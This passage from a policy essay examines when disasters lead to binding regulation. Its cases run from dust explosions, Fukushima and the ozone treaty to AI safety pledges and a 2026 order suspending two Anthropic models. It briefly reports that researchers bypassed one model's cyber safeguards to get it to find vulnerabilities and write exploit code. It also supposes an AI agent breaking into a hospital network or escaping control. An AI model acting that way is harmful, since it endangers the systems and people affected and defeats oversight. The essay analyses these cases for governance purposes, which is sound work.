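The Cybersecurity Framework did not displace a law that was about to pass, because a cybersecurity bill for critical infrastructure had already failed in the Senate in 2012, before Obama ordered the framework's creation. The framework may still have made a second attempt at legislation less likely.

### Twenty years of advice on combustible dust

Sugar, flour, plastic and metal can explode when they hang in the air as fine dust. A small explosion inside a machine shakes loose the dust that has settled around the building, and this dust can fuel a much larger explosion.

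The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents. Congress created it in 1990 on the model of the NTSB, and it has fewer than 50 employees, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). After three dust explosions killed 14 workers in 2003, the CSB identified 281 dust incidents between 1980 and 2005 that together killed 119 people, according to a CSB *Status Change Summary*.

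In its *Combustible Dust Hazard Investigation* (November 2006), the CSB recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, issue a binding dust standard for general industry. Much of the content already existed in detailed codes published by the National Fire Protection Association, a private body. The CSB also suggested that OSHA run a special inspection programme for the industries most at risk while it wrote the standard. OSHA started one in 2007.

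In February 2008, dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. Within three months, the House of Representatives voted 247 to 165 for a bill that would have given OSHA 90 days to issue an interim rule and 18 months to issue a final one, according to *House Passes Worker Protection Against Combustible Dust Explosion and Fire Act* (2008), an announcement from Nancy Pelosi's office. The day before the vote, the Bush administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2008) had warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. It objected that the bill would affect as many as 200,000 workplaces in very different industries, that the deadlines were too short, and that OSHA already enforced seventeen standards that gave some protection. The Senate sent the bill to a committee, and it never became law.

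OSHA could still have acted without Congress, and in April 2009, under a new president, it said it would. It held public meetings and consulted experts. Next it had to convene a panel on the effects on small businesses, but it kept postponing it. The CSB's *Rulemaking Watch* (2017) lists nine successive dates for the panel, from April 2011 to October 2016. On 30 March 2017 OSHA withdrew the proposal because of "resource constraints and other priorities". President Trump had taken office ten weeks earlier, but OSHA had already been missing its dates under President Obama, so the change of president cannot fully explain the outcome.

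Two months after the withdrawal, dust explosions at the Didion corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, killed five workers. OSHA had inspected the mill in 2013 and noticed that an explosion in a dust collector could spread back into the building. No standard required Didion to prevent that spread, so OSHA sent a letter recommending voluntary improvements. It had no procedure for checking whether the company made them. The CSB's *Investigation Report* on Didion concludes that installing the missing safeguards could have made the accident less severe.

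In this case, a ready proposal and a shocking accident were not enough to produce a binding rule. In April 2008 there was a technical text, an official recommendation, a recent disaster and a majority in one chamber of Congress, but the president was unwilling to impose the cost on 200,000 workplaces. Later, the agency was unwilling to put the rule ahead of its other work.

This case offers some evidence for the substitute view, though it concerns partial rules more than pledges. The White House used existing standards as an argument against a new one. The CSB had proposed the inspection programme as a stopgap until OSHA issued a standard. OSHA revised the programme in 2023 but had still not issued the standard. Inspectors found thousands of violations of existing rules, but they could not penalise companies for hazards those rules did not cover.

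The CSB replaced its 2006 recommendation with a broader one in December 2023. AIHA's *Site of 2017 Combustible Dust Explosions Implements CSB Recommendations* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Didion had carried out everything the CSB had asked of it, while three recommendations to OSHA from the same investigation remained open. Recommendations sometimes work, especially on a company that has just had an explosion, but they have not produced a rule for mills that have not had one. For the second year in a row, the White House has proposed ending the CSB's funding, although KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reports that a House committee voted to keep its $14 million budget.

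### Fukushima and the treaty amendment

Governments' response to the Fukushima accident also stalled at non-binding pledges. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. It was a warning to every other country whose reactors might lose power in a flood. The Option Space, a newsletter, points out that the accident had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led to a voluntary plan instead of new treaties.

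Ministers met in June 2011, and on 13 September the IAEA's governing board adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. It covered twelve areas, including safety assessments, emergency planning and inspections by foreign experts. But the inspections would take place only "upon request", as DW's *'Too weak'* (2011) noted. The United States, India, China and Pakistan had resisted compulsory inspections, the journalist Fredrik Dahl reported, and successive drafts put increasing emphasis on the plan's voluntary nature. Canada joined the consensus, although it told the board that people would see the result as "a timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011).

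Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing an amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces the proposal, which would have required new plants to meet the objective of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that contaminate land for a long time. Countries would also have had to apply this objective to existing plants to find and make suitable improvements. This second requirement was the expensive one because most of the world's reactors were already running.

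The members of the convention could have made this binding. In April 2014 two-thirds of those voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. Under the convention's rules, the conference had to seek consensus, but if that failed, it could adopt an amendment by a vote of two-thirds of all members (52 of 77). Once three-quarters of the members had ratified the amendment, it would have applied to the countries that ratified it.

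The conference never voted on the amendment. Its members decided to proceed only by consensus, which gave every country a veto, and on 9 February 2015 they adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. A senior US official argued that ratifying an amendment would have distracted countries from getting everyone to take part in the existing convention, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, said that some governments could hardly have got the change through their own parliaments and that many feared the cost of refitting old plants.

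The declaration kept most of the Swiss objective but weakened the duty. Its principles are meant to guide countries "as appropriate", and existing plants need only "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. It asks governments to describe what they have done in the national reports that other members review, so a country that does nothing may at least have to explain why to them.

Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, offered the declaration after months of meetings had shown that the amendment could not get consensus. So this is not clearly a case of substitution, even though the declaration took the amendment's place on the same day. Without the declaration, the Swiss might have gone home with nothing, or they might have forced a vote. A treaty rule that bound only some countries could still have put pressure on the rest. Grossi thought a split into two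 sets of rules would be "a clear loss". His fear was reasonable, but acting on it let the least willing countries set the terms for everyone.

A similar objective became binding where an institution already had the power to impose it. The European Union added one to its nuclear safety directive in July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference, and the US regulator later made a rule for American plants. The disagreement in Vienna was therefore partly about whether other countries should have a say in a government's nuclear safety.

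### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or some other object and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with the test system. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone.

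The NTSB blamed the driver, but also Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. It recommended that the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), require companies that wanted to test self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and then check whether their safeguards were good enough. It asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test.

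NHTSA had been inviting companies to publish such assessments since 2017, and only a minority had done so. It kept to the voluntary approach instead of starting to write a compulsory rule. Federal officials argued that early rules could hold back a technology that might save many lives. In 2020 NHTSA added a website where companies could volunteer information about their tests. Here the voluntary scheme probably made inaction easier, because the regulator could answer a request for compulsory assessments by pointing to the optional ones.

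NHTSA did impose a binding duty in June 2021, though a different one. It ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars or advanced driver assistance, the most serious within one day, and threatened fines for failing to report. In 2024 the self-driving company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after it left out of its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

The Uber death may have contributed little to NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which came more than three years later, after a series of crashes involving driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. The order requires companies to report crashes after they happen, whereas the NTSB wanted someone to check the safeguards before a car went on the road. The order was easier to issue because NHTSA could use its existing power to demand information when looking for safety defects, without a new statute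 or a full rulemaking. NHTSA could loosen the order almost as easily, and in 2025 it gave companies five days to file reports that had been due in one.

### AI pledges since Bletchley

Few AI regulators had even that kind of power in November 2023, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together on understanding the risks. The declaration created no legal duties, but it helped start an international scientific report on AI safety and further meetings at which governments could ask more of companies.

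At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including most of the leading developers, made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would measure them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own limits.

About a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by early 2025. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) explains why these were hard to rely on. Each company chose its own thresholds, so one company could consider a model too dangerous to release while another considered a similar model acceptable. Meta, for example, required safeguards only if a model had all the abilities needed for a particular attack, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some of them. Companies also checked their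 own compliance. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, although it had promised to report such information publicly. It published one some weeks later, when people were already using the model.

Competition can weaken a pledge that nobody can enforce, as happened with Anthropic's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, published before the Bletchley summit, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. By early 2025, as Ayobami describes it, Anthropic had added a footnote under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or came close to a dangerous level of capability without adequate protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it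 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

A company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, so the change is not necessarily cynical. Ayobami calls the earlier exception understandable for the same reason, but argues that competing companies should not decide when safeguards can be dropped. The rewritten policy gives up the pause when rivals are close behind, which is when pausing would hurt a company most and when it is most tempted to cut corners. A legal duty on every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping, at least among companies the law could reach.

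Governments have also moved away from some of what they said at Bletchley. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. Later that year the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on security. It then returned to oversight in voluntary form with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. Liu notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, and that some people immediately called on Congress to make the reviews mandatory. Three months after the order, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord.

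It is hard to judge whether these pledges have displaced binding rules, because Congress had no frontier AI bill close to passing that a pledge could have stopped. There is better evidence that pledges are a step towards binding rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is recognisably the document companies had promised in Seoul, so legislators had a working format to copy.

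Laws such as SB 53 copied the format of company safety frameworks more than the promises in them. Ayobami compares the frameworks with the tests that banks used before the financial crisis to see whether they could survive a recession. Banks chose their own recession scenarios until a 2010 law led the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set them. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so developers still choose their own thresholds. They can also change a framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it did not require the company to keep that pledge.

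## Binding mandates

SB 53 became law without a disaster, while the Fukushima meltdowns led only to an action plan and a declaration. Whether an incident leads to legal duties therefore depends on more than the amount of harm. Existing institutions and the cost of the proposed duty also matter, sometimes more than the incident itself.

### Five conditions for a treaty

Norman, writing in The Option Space, asks when a warning shot leads countries to make an international agreement. Norman's answer, based on a comparison of past disasters, is that this is more likely if five conditions are already in place:

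- an institution with enough technical expertise and diplomatic standing to bring countries together and draft a text;
- clear attribution, so that nobody can seriously dispute the cause;
- harm that crosses borders and gives several countries a direct stake;
- aligned politics, meaning that the countries that matter have reasons to cooperate that outweigh their rivalry;
- an available solution that governments can adopt quickly.

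The list resembles Kingdon's account of policy windows, but applies to negotiations between countries.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The fallout crossed borders, and its composition pointed to a Soviet reactor. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, and its leaders had begun to promise more openness. Government experts met in Vienna in July 1986 to draft two treaties, and the IAEA's member states adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The drafters could work from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

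Norman argues that the treaties would probably have taken years without the IAEA. Western governments and Moscow might each have refused to attend a conference called by the other. A veto could have blocked the UN Security Council, and the OECD did not include the Soviet Union. Even the treaty banning landmines, which was negotiated unusually fast, took 14 months. The argument is plausible, but it can't be tested.

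The two treaties imposed few obligations. The first requires a country to give prompt warning of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, and to say where and when it happened. The second sets out how a country can ask for help, but does not oblige others to provide it. Neither required governments to alter their reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does cover the plants, followed only in 1994, and it was loose enough that Switzerland tried to tighten it twenty years later. Chernobyl is good evidence that an accident can quickly produce a duty to share information, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for a duty to spend money.

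### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 imposed expensive obligations. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but industry resisted wider limits. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Just over two years later, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later strengthened the treaty, and The Option Space reports that they have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

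When the ozone hole was reported in May 1985, the UN Environment Programme had already been hosting negotiations for years, and countries had signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, two months earlier. The convention required no cuts, but negotiators could later add them to it. Norman also credits Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN programme, who brokered compromises, and George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who persuaded an administration that generally disliked regulation.

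The other conditions fit less well. The chemical company DuPont worked on substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In Norman's account, however, DuPont came to support regulation because it had already developed profitable substitutes. The solution was available in the sense that chemists knew roughly what to make, but the treaty helped bring it to market.

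Attribution was also incomplete when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Two weeks later, an expedition that had been flying instruments through the hole announced strong evidence that they had. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, maintained that delegates had deliberately left the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. Public alarm about it may still have affected what governments were willing to sign. But they based their decision mainly on a theory and computer models, before anyone could show that people had been harmed.

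### A small and selected set of cases

Norman chose well-documented cases that people in AI governance often cite and that differed in how much cooperation followed. The table compares the main ones, along with Fukushima, on the five conditions. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Event | Institution | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Solution | Binding international result |
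|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Clear | No | No | Mostly domestic | None |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Incomplete | Expected | Yes, by 1987 | Partly ready | Montreal Protocol, in just over two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Clear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties, in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Clear | Little | No | Yes, the Swiss text | None |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Mostly not | Partly ready | WHO Pandemic Agreement, after more than three years of talks |

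Every event in the table had an institution ready, so the table cannot show whether one is necessary. COVID-19 led to a binding treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, even though governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. This suggests that a treaty does not need all five conditions, though it may be worse without them. The Pandemic Agreement has no direct enforcement authority, and the United States is not part of it.

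The conditions also come from the same few cases that seem to confirm them. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so five events are too few to show which conditions matter. Norman offers the list as a "rough map" and warns that the conditions overlap.

Small changes in what counts as success would change the result. The Option Space treats the 2003 SARS outbreak as a warning that produced no new treaty. But governments responded by revising the already binding International Health Regulations, greatly widening the range of outbreaks they have to report. SARS would count as a success if the measure were new legal duties instead of new treaties.

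The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is also hard to fit. No nuclear weapon went off, so there was no cross-border harm, yet within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed, with Britain, to a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Norman mentions the crisis only as a parallel. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, so the crisis was not the treaty's only cause. Still, the crisis suggests that a near miss can be enough to bring about an agreement when the governments that must sign it are the ones that could have destroyed each other.

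Aligned politics, like an open policy window, is hard to recognise before an agreement is signed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, offer a more specific test. They think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because the plan seemed to lock in America's nuclear lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb. On this view, a country that is behind in AI will not accept a treaty that keeps it behind, however alarming the incident that prompted it. Diplomats could check a draft treaty for this problem before an incident happens.

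### Deaths from a medicine

A domestic law does not need agreement between rival countries, but it can stall for similar reasons. In 1933 officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began pressing to replace the 1906 law on food and medicines. The agency's own history, *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, describes how journalists and consumer groups helped to pressure a reluctant Congress. FDA staff exhibited harmful products that were legal to sell, including an eyelash dye that had blinded women. Interest groups fought over the bill in what *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a history of the law, calls a five-year struggle.

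In autumn 1937, the Tennessee company Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its safety, and the law did not require a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining bottles, but they had legal grounds to seize them only because Massengill had labelled the product an "elixir", which meant that it should contain alcohol, and it contained none.

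Congress passed the new law in June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, and the FDA could refuse.

This response depended on what officials did with the deaths as well as on the deaths themselves. The company's owner denied responsibility, and Congress could have treated the case as the fault of one careless firm. But Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, whose department included the FDA, sent Congress a report that used the case to show what was wrong with the law. It explained that the FDA had been able to seize the drug only because it was mislabeled, and it proposed that new drugs should need approval before sale. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason Foundation's review of a later book by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, credits Carpenter with carefully documenting how FDA officials exploited opportunities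 to expand their influence, and the sulfanilamide deaths were a very large opportunity.

The bill that Congress had been debating since 1933 mostly covered labels, advertising, cosmetics and factory inspections. The requirement to show that a drug was safe before selling it, which turned out to be the most important part, entered it only after the deaths. Officials could add this clause within months because the bill was already moving through Congress, though they had no complete solution ready beforehand. Someone preparing for an AI incident might do better with an unfinished bill that has sponsors than with a perfect draft without them.

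Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, observe that scholars routinely say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The events scholars cite range from Upton Sinclair's novel about meat-packing to the gas leak at Bhopal in India. This variety is a reason for caution, because if a novel, a research report and a chemical disaster can all count as the crisis, a historian can find one before almost any law.

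### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Computer programs were doing much of the trading, faster than any person could follow. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. Shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent, while others sold for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

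The first binding response took five weeks. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Regulators later replaced these pauses with price limits that prevent most extreme trades.

Nobody had yet established the cause. The official report, published at the end of September, gave a central role to one investment firm's automated sale of about $4.1 billion in futures contracts. In 2015 US prosecutors also blamed a trader in London who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. The pauses did not depend on either explanation, because a sudden fall looks the same to an exchange whatever caused it. The exchanges already had the necessary equipment and authority, and had halted the whole market in earlier crashes.

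A broader rule for automated trading, by contrast, was never adopted. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, asked for ideas in 2013 and proposed a rule in 2015. The rule would have required some trading firms to register with the CFTC, test their programs, install controls to stop faulty orders and keep their source code available for inspection. Firms regarded the code as their most valuable secret and objected strongly, and a revised version in 2016 did not satisfy them. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and later adopted short principles that put the main duty on exchanges.

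The narrow rule limited the damage from a malfunction, while the broad one would have let a regulator examine the systems that might malfunction. The broad rule would also have been a greater burden on the firms, and regulators proposed it five years after the crash. After an AI incident, a duty to shut down a misbehaving agent would probably likewise come much sooner than a duty to let inspectors examine the model.

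### When an incident loosens the rules

People who hope for a warning shot usually assume that any law it produces will be stricter. American gun laws are a good test of that assumption because the country has fifty state legislatures and many shootings.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses about 25 years of data on public mass shootings and state gun legislation, including more than 20,000 bills, to compare states that had a mass shooting with states that did not. The time and place of these shootings are close to random, at least compared with the slow changes that normally affect gun laws, so a difference between the states in the following year is probably an effect of the shooting. This is much stronger evidence than a few famous disasters, because the study also includes shootings that were not followed by new gun laws.

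A mass shooting led legislators in that state to introduce about 15 per cent more gun bills over the next year. Mass shootings got far more attention than their share of deaths would suggest. According to slides on the study by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra, public mass shootings accounted for 940 of the 856,897 firearm deaths between 1989 and 2014, or about 0.1 per cent.

In states with a Republican-controlled legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, and no significant effect under Democratic legislatures. Still, some shootings have plainly led to stricter laws, and a real effect can be too small or irregular for this kind of study to detect.

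Legislators who loosened the rules may still have been responding to the shooting. Many of them believe that armed citizens can stop an attacker, so they see a shooting as a reason to let more people carry guns. The same event supported opposite laws, depending on what the people in power already believed.

Something similar could happen with AI. After an AI agent breaks into a hospital network, one legislature might restrict the release of capable agents, while another might lift existing restrictions because it decides that hospitals need such agents to defend themselves. The analogy is imperfect because American parties had fixed positions on guns long before these shootings, whereas opinion on AI is less settled. That makes the direction of an AI law harder to predict, but may also make it easier to influence.

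Organised groups can change the pattern. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of stricter gun laws to be better informed and better prepared with specific policies whenever the issue returned to the news. Opponents of stricter laws had organised too. The same article reports that more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

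### AI laws without a disaster

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. It based the proposal on European product safety law, which already covered products such as toys and lifts. Legislators strengthened the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT made those models famous. Even if ChatGPT's release counts as a warning shot, the main proposal came before it. The act became law in 2024, when no AI catastrophe had killed anyone.

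In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down completely and let the state sue over serious harm. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53. New York passed the RAISE Act the same year. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also requires large developers to publish and implement a safety framework, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

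China's Interim Measures for generative AI, binding since August 2023, require providers whose services could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules mostly concern content and security, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values", and that preventing catastrophes was not their main purpose.

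These laws disprove the claim that binding AI rules need a disaster first. A narrower claim could still be true, that only a disaster will produce rules that cost companies a lot. SB 53 fits this claim quite well. The bill with the shutdown duty failed, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their plans, follow them and report certain incidents. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, although the AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to withdraw one. The medicines law of 1938 also fits, since its costly clause came after the deaths.

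The narrower claim may describe what usually happens, but it has at least one large exception, the Montreal Protocol. Governments agreed to halve the use of a profitable group of chemicals because of harm that scientists had mostly predicted, although the main producer expected to sell the replacement. Norman also mentions the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, which countries negotiated before any major disaster in either place, though giving up military bases on the moon was easier because no country had any.

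### Rules prepared in advance

Officials who expect an incident to give them only a few months of attention can do much of the work beforehand. Chatham House recommends dormant agreements, texts that governments draft in calm periods and keep until the politics change. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that replaced CFCs but strongly warm the climate. A draft backed by the United States was ready years before enough countries supported it, so the final agreement came relatively quickly once they did.

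According to Chatham House, countries should settle the difficult parts of such a draft in advance, which are its scope, main obligations, technical terms and, in outline, how they will manage compliance. The rest should come in modules, so that negotiators can use the section that fits the incident, such as the one on biological weapons or the one on financial systems. Existing bodies should be ready to monitor the agreement. Countries can help to write a draft without promising to sign it, which makes it easier for reluctant governments to take part. But governments may also agree easily to a text they don't expect to have to follow. The Kigali draft concerned a treaty that already had members, money and a record of success, and AI has no such treaty to amend.

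Automatic triggers go further, because nobody has to make a political decision on the day. The best-tested examples come from stock exchanges. After the flash crash, American regulators lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7 per cent fall in prices. In March 2020, when investors panicked about COVID-19, prices fell that far on four days, and trading stopped automatically for 15 minutes each time.

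A badly chosen trigger can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading after a 5 per cent fall and ended it for the day after 7 per cent. Prices hit both limits on the first day. Investors then seem to have hurried to sell before the next closure, the market closed early again three days later, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. Price falls can be measured exactly, but someone would have to decide whether an AI trigger such as "loss of control" had occurred, and a company expecting a shutdown would have a reason to argue that it had not.

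A trigger can also depend on what a model can do, so that the duty begins before any incident. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework in 2025 that uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. Zhang and colleagues want China to require developers to adopt such policies, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which reduce losses. The requirement would make a dangerous test result legally significant even if nobody was hurt, but it depends on tests that can detect the ability in time.

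The third kind of preparation is an emergency power, which lets officials act first and explain later. In June 2026 the US government used an existing power in a new way to restrict two AI models.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners could use it for defensive security work.

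Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

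According to the best-supported account, a report by researchers at Amazon prompted the order. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic later confirmed that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report.

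People disagree about how alarming the report was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that older and weaker models, including one of its own small ones, could produce the same exploit code, and that the work was routine defence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work also considered it defensive research. Hoefer adds that officials may also have been motivated by fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That account rests on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

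If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass was weak evidence of a new danger, though it showed that safeguards on a heavily tested model could fail within days. Officials had a few hours to judge it and may reasonably have feared something worse. They did not publish their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether they overreacted.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to the legal site Lawfare, the letter takes effect at once, whereas an ordinary rule would usually involve notice and public comment. BIS had sent such letters to the chip company Nvidia about sales to China as recently as the previous year, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

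The letter cited as authority a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited an export regulation on items that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both were a poor fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation covers a defined set of countries, while the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never gets the model's weights or source code. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software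 was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters did not think BIS already had it.

The government's best reply is probably that a rival with access to a model can copy its abilities. In a process called distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. In reply, Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States explicitly excludes that version.

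An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that the letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and address them. The company had also trained a new filter. By its own figures, the filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it refused harmless requests more often.

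The episode began with a binding order and ended mostly in promises. Anthropic said it would give the government early access to important new models, quickly share information about serious bypasses, and work with other companies on a common scale for rating them, which it presented as voluntary. The legal duty had lasted 18 days. It applied to only one company, so a competitor with an equally capable model would have had no such duty.

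Critics objected mainly to the procedure. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the order amounts to the compulsory approval system that the president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed. It adds that the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the order could look like punishment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block an unsafe model, but wanted that power to come from a statute with a clear and fair process.

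Had Congress written a suspension power for AI, it could have specified the kind of evidence that justifies a suspension and given the company a quick way to challenge it. BIS could do part of this without Congress. Mondaq suggests that BIS publish technical thresholds for the models it is worried about, under a temporary category in the export rules, so that all developers know in advance when they need a licence. The courts would still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

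## Durable enforcement

Statutes usually last much longer than the 18-day order against Claude Fable 5, but a statute can remain law for years without changing what any company does. Whether it changes company behavior depends mostly on what officials set up after the vote, when few people are paying attention.

### What a law needs after it passes

Suppose a parliament, alarmed by an escaped AI agent, passes a law that requires developers to report serious incidents. An agency then has to write implementing rules on who must report, on what form and by when. The rules have to define "serious incident" clearly enough for an engineer reading a log to tell whether one has happened. The agency needs staff who understand the reports, and inspections or some other way to discover incidents that companies kept quiet about. It has to use its penalties when it catches a violation, or companies will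 learn to ignore them. All of this then has to survive the next government, which may have campaigned against it.

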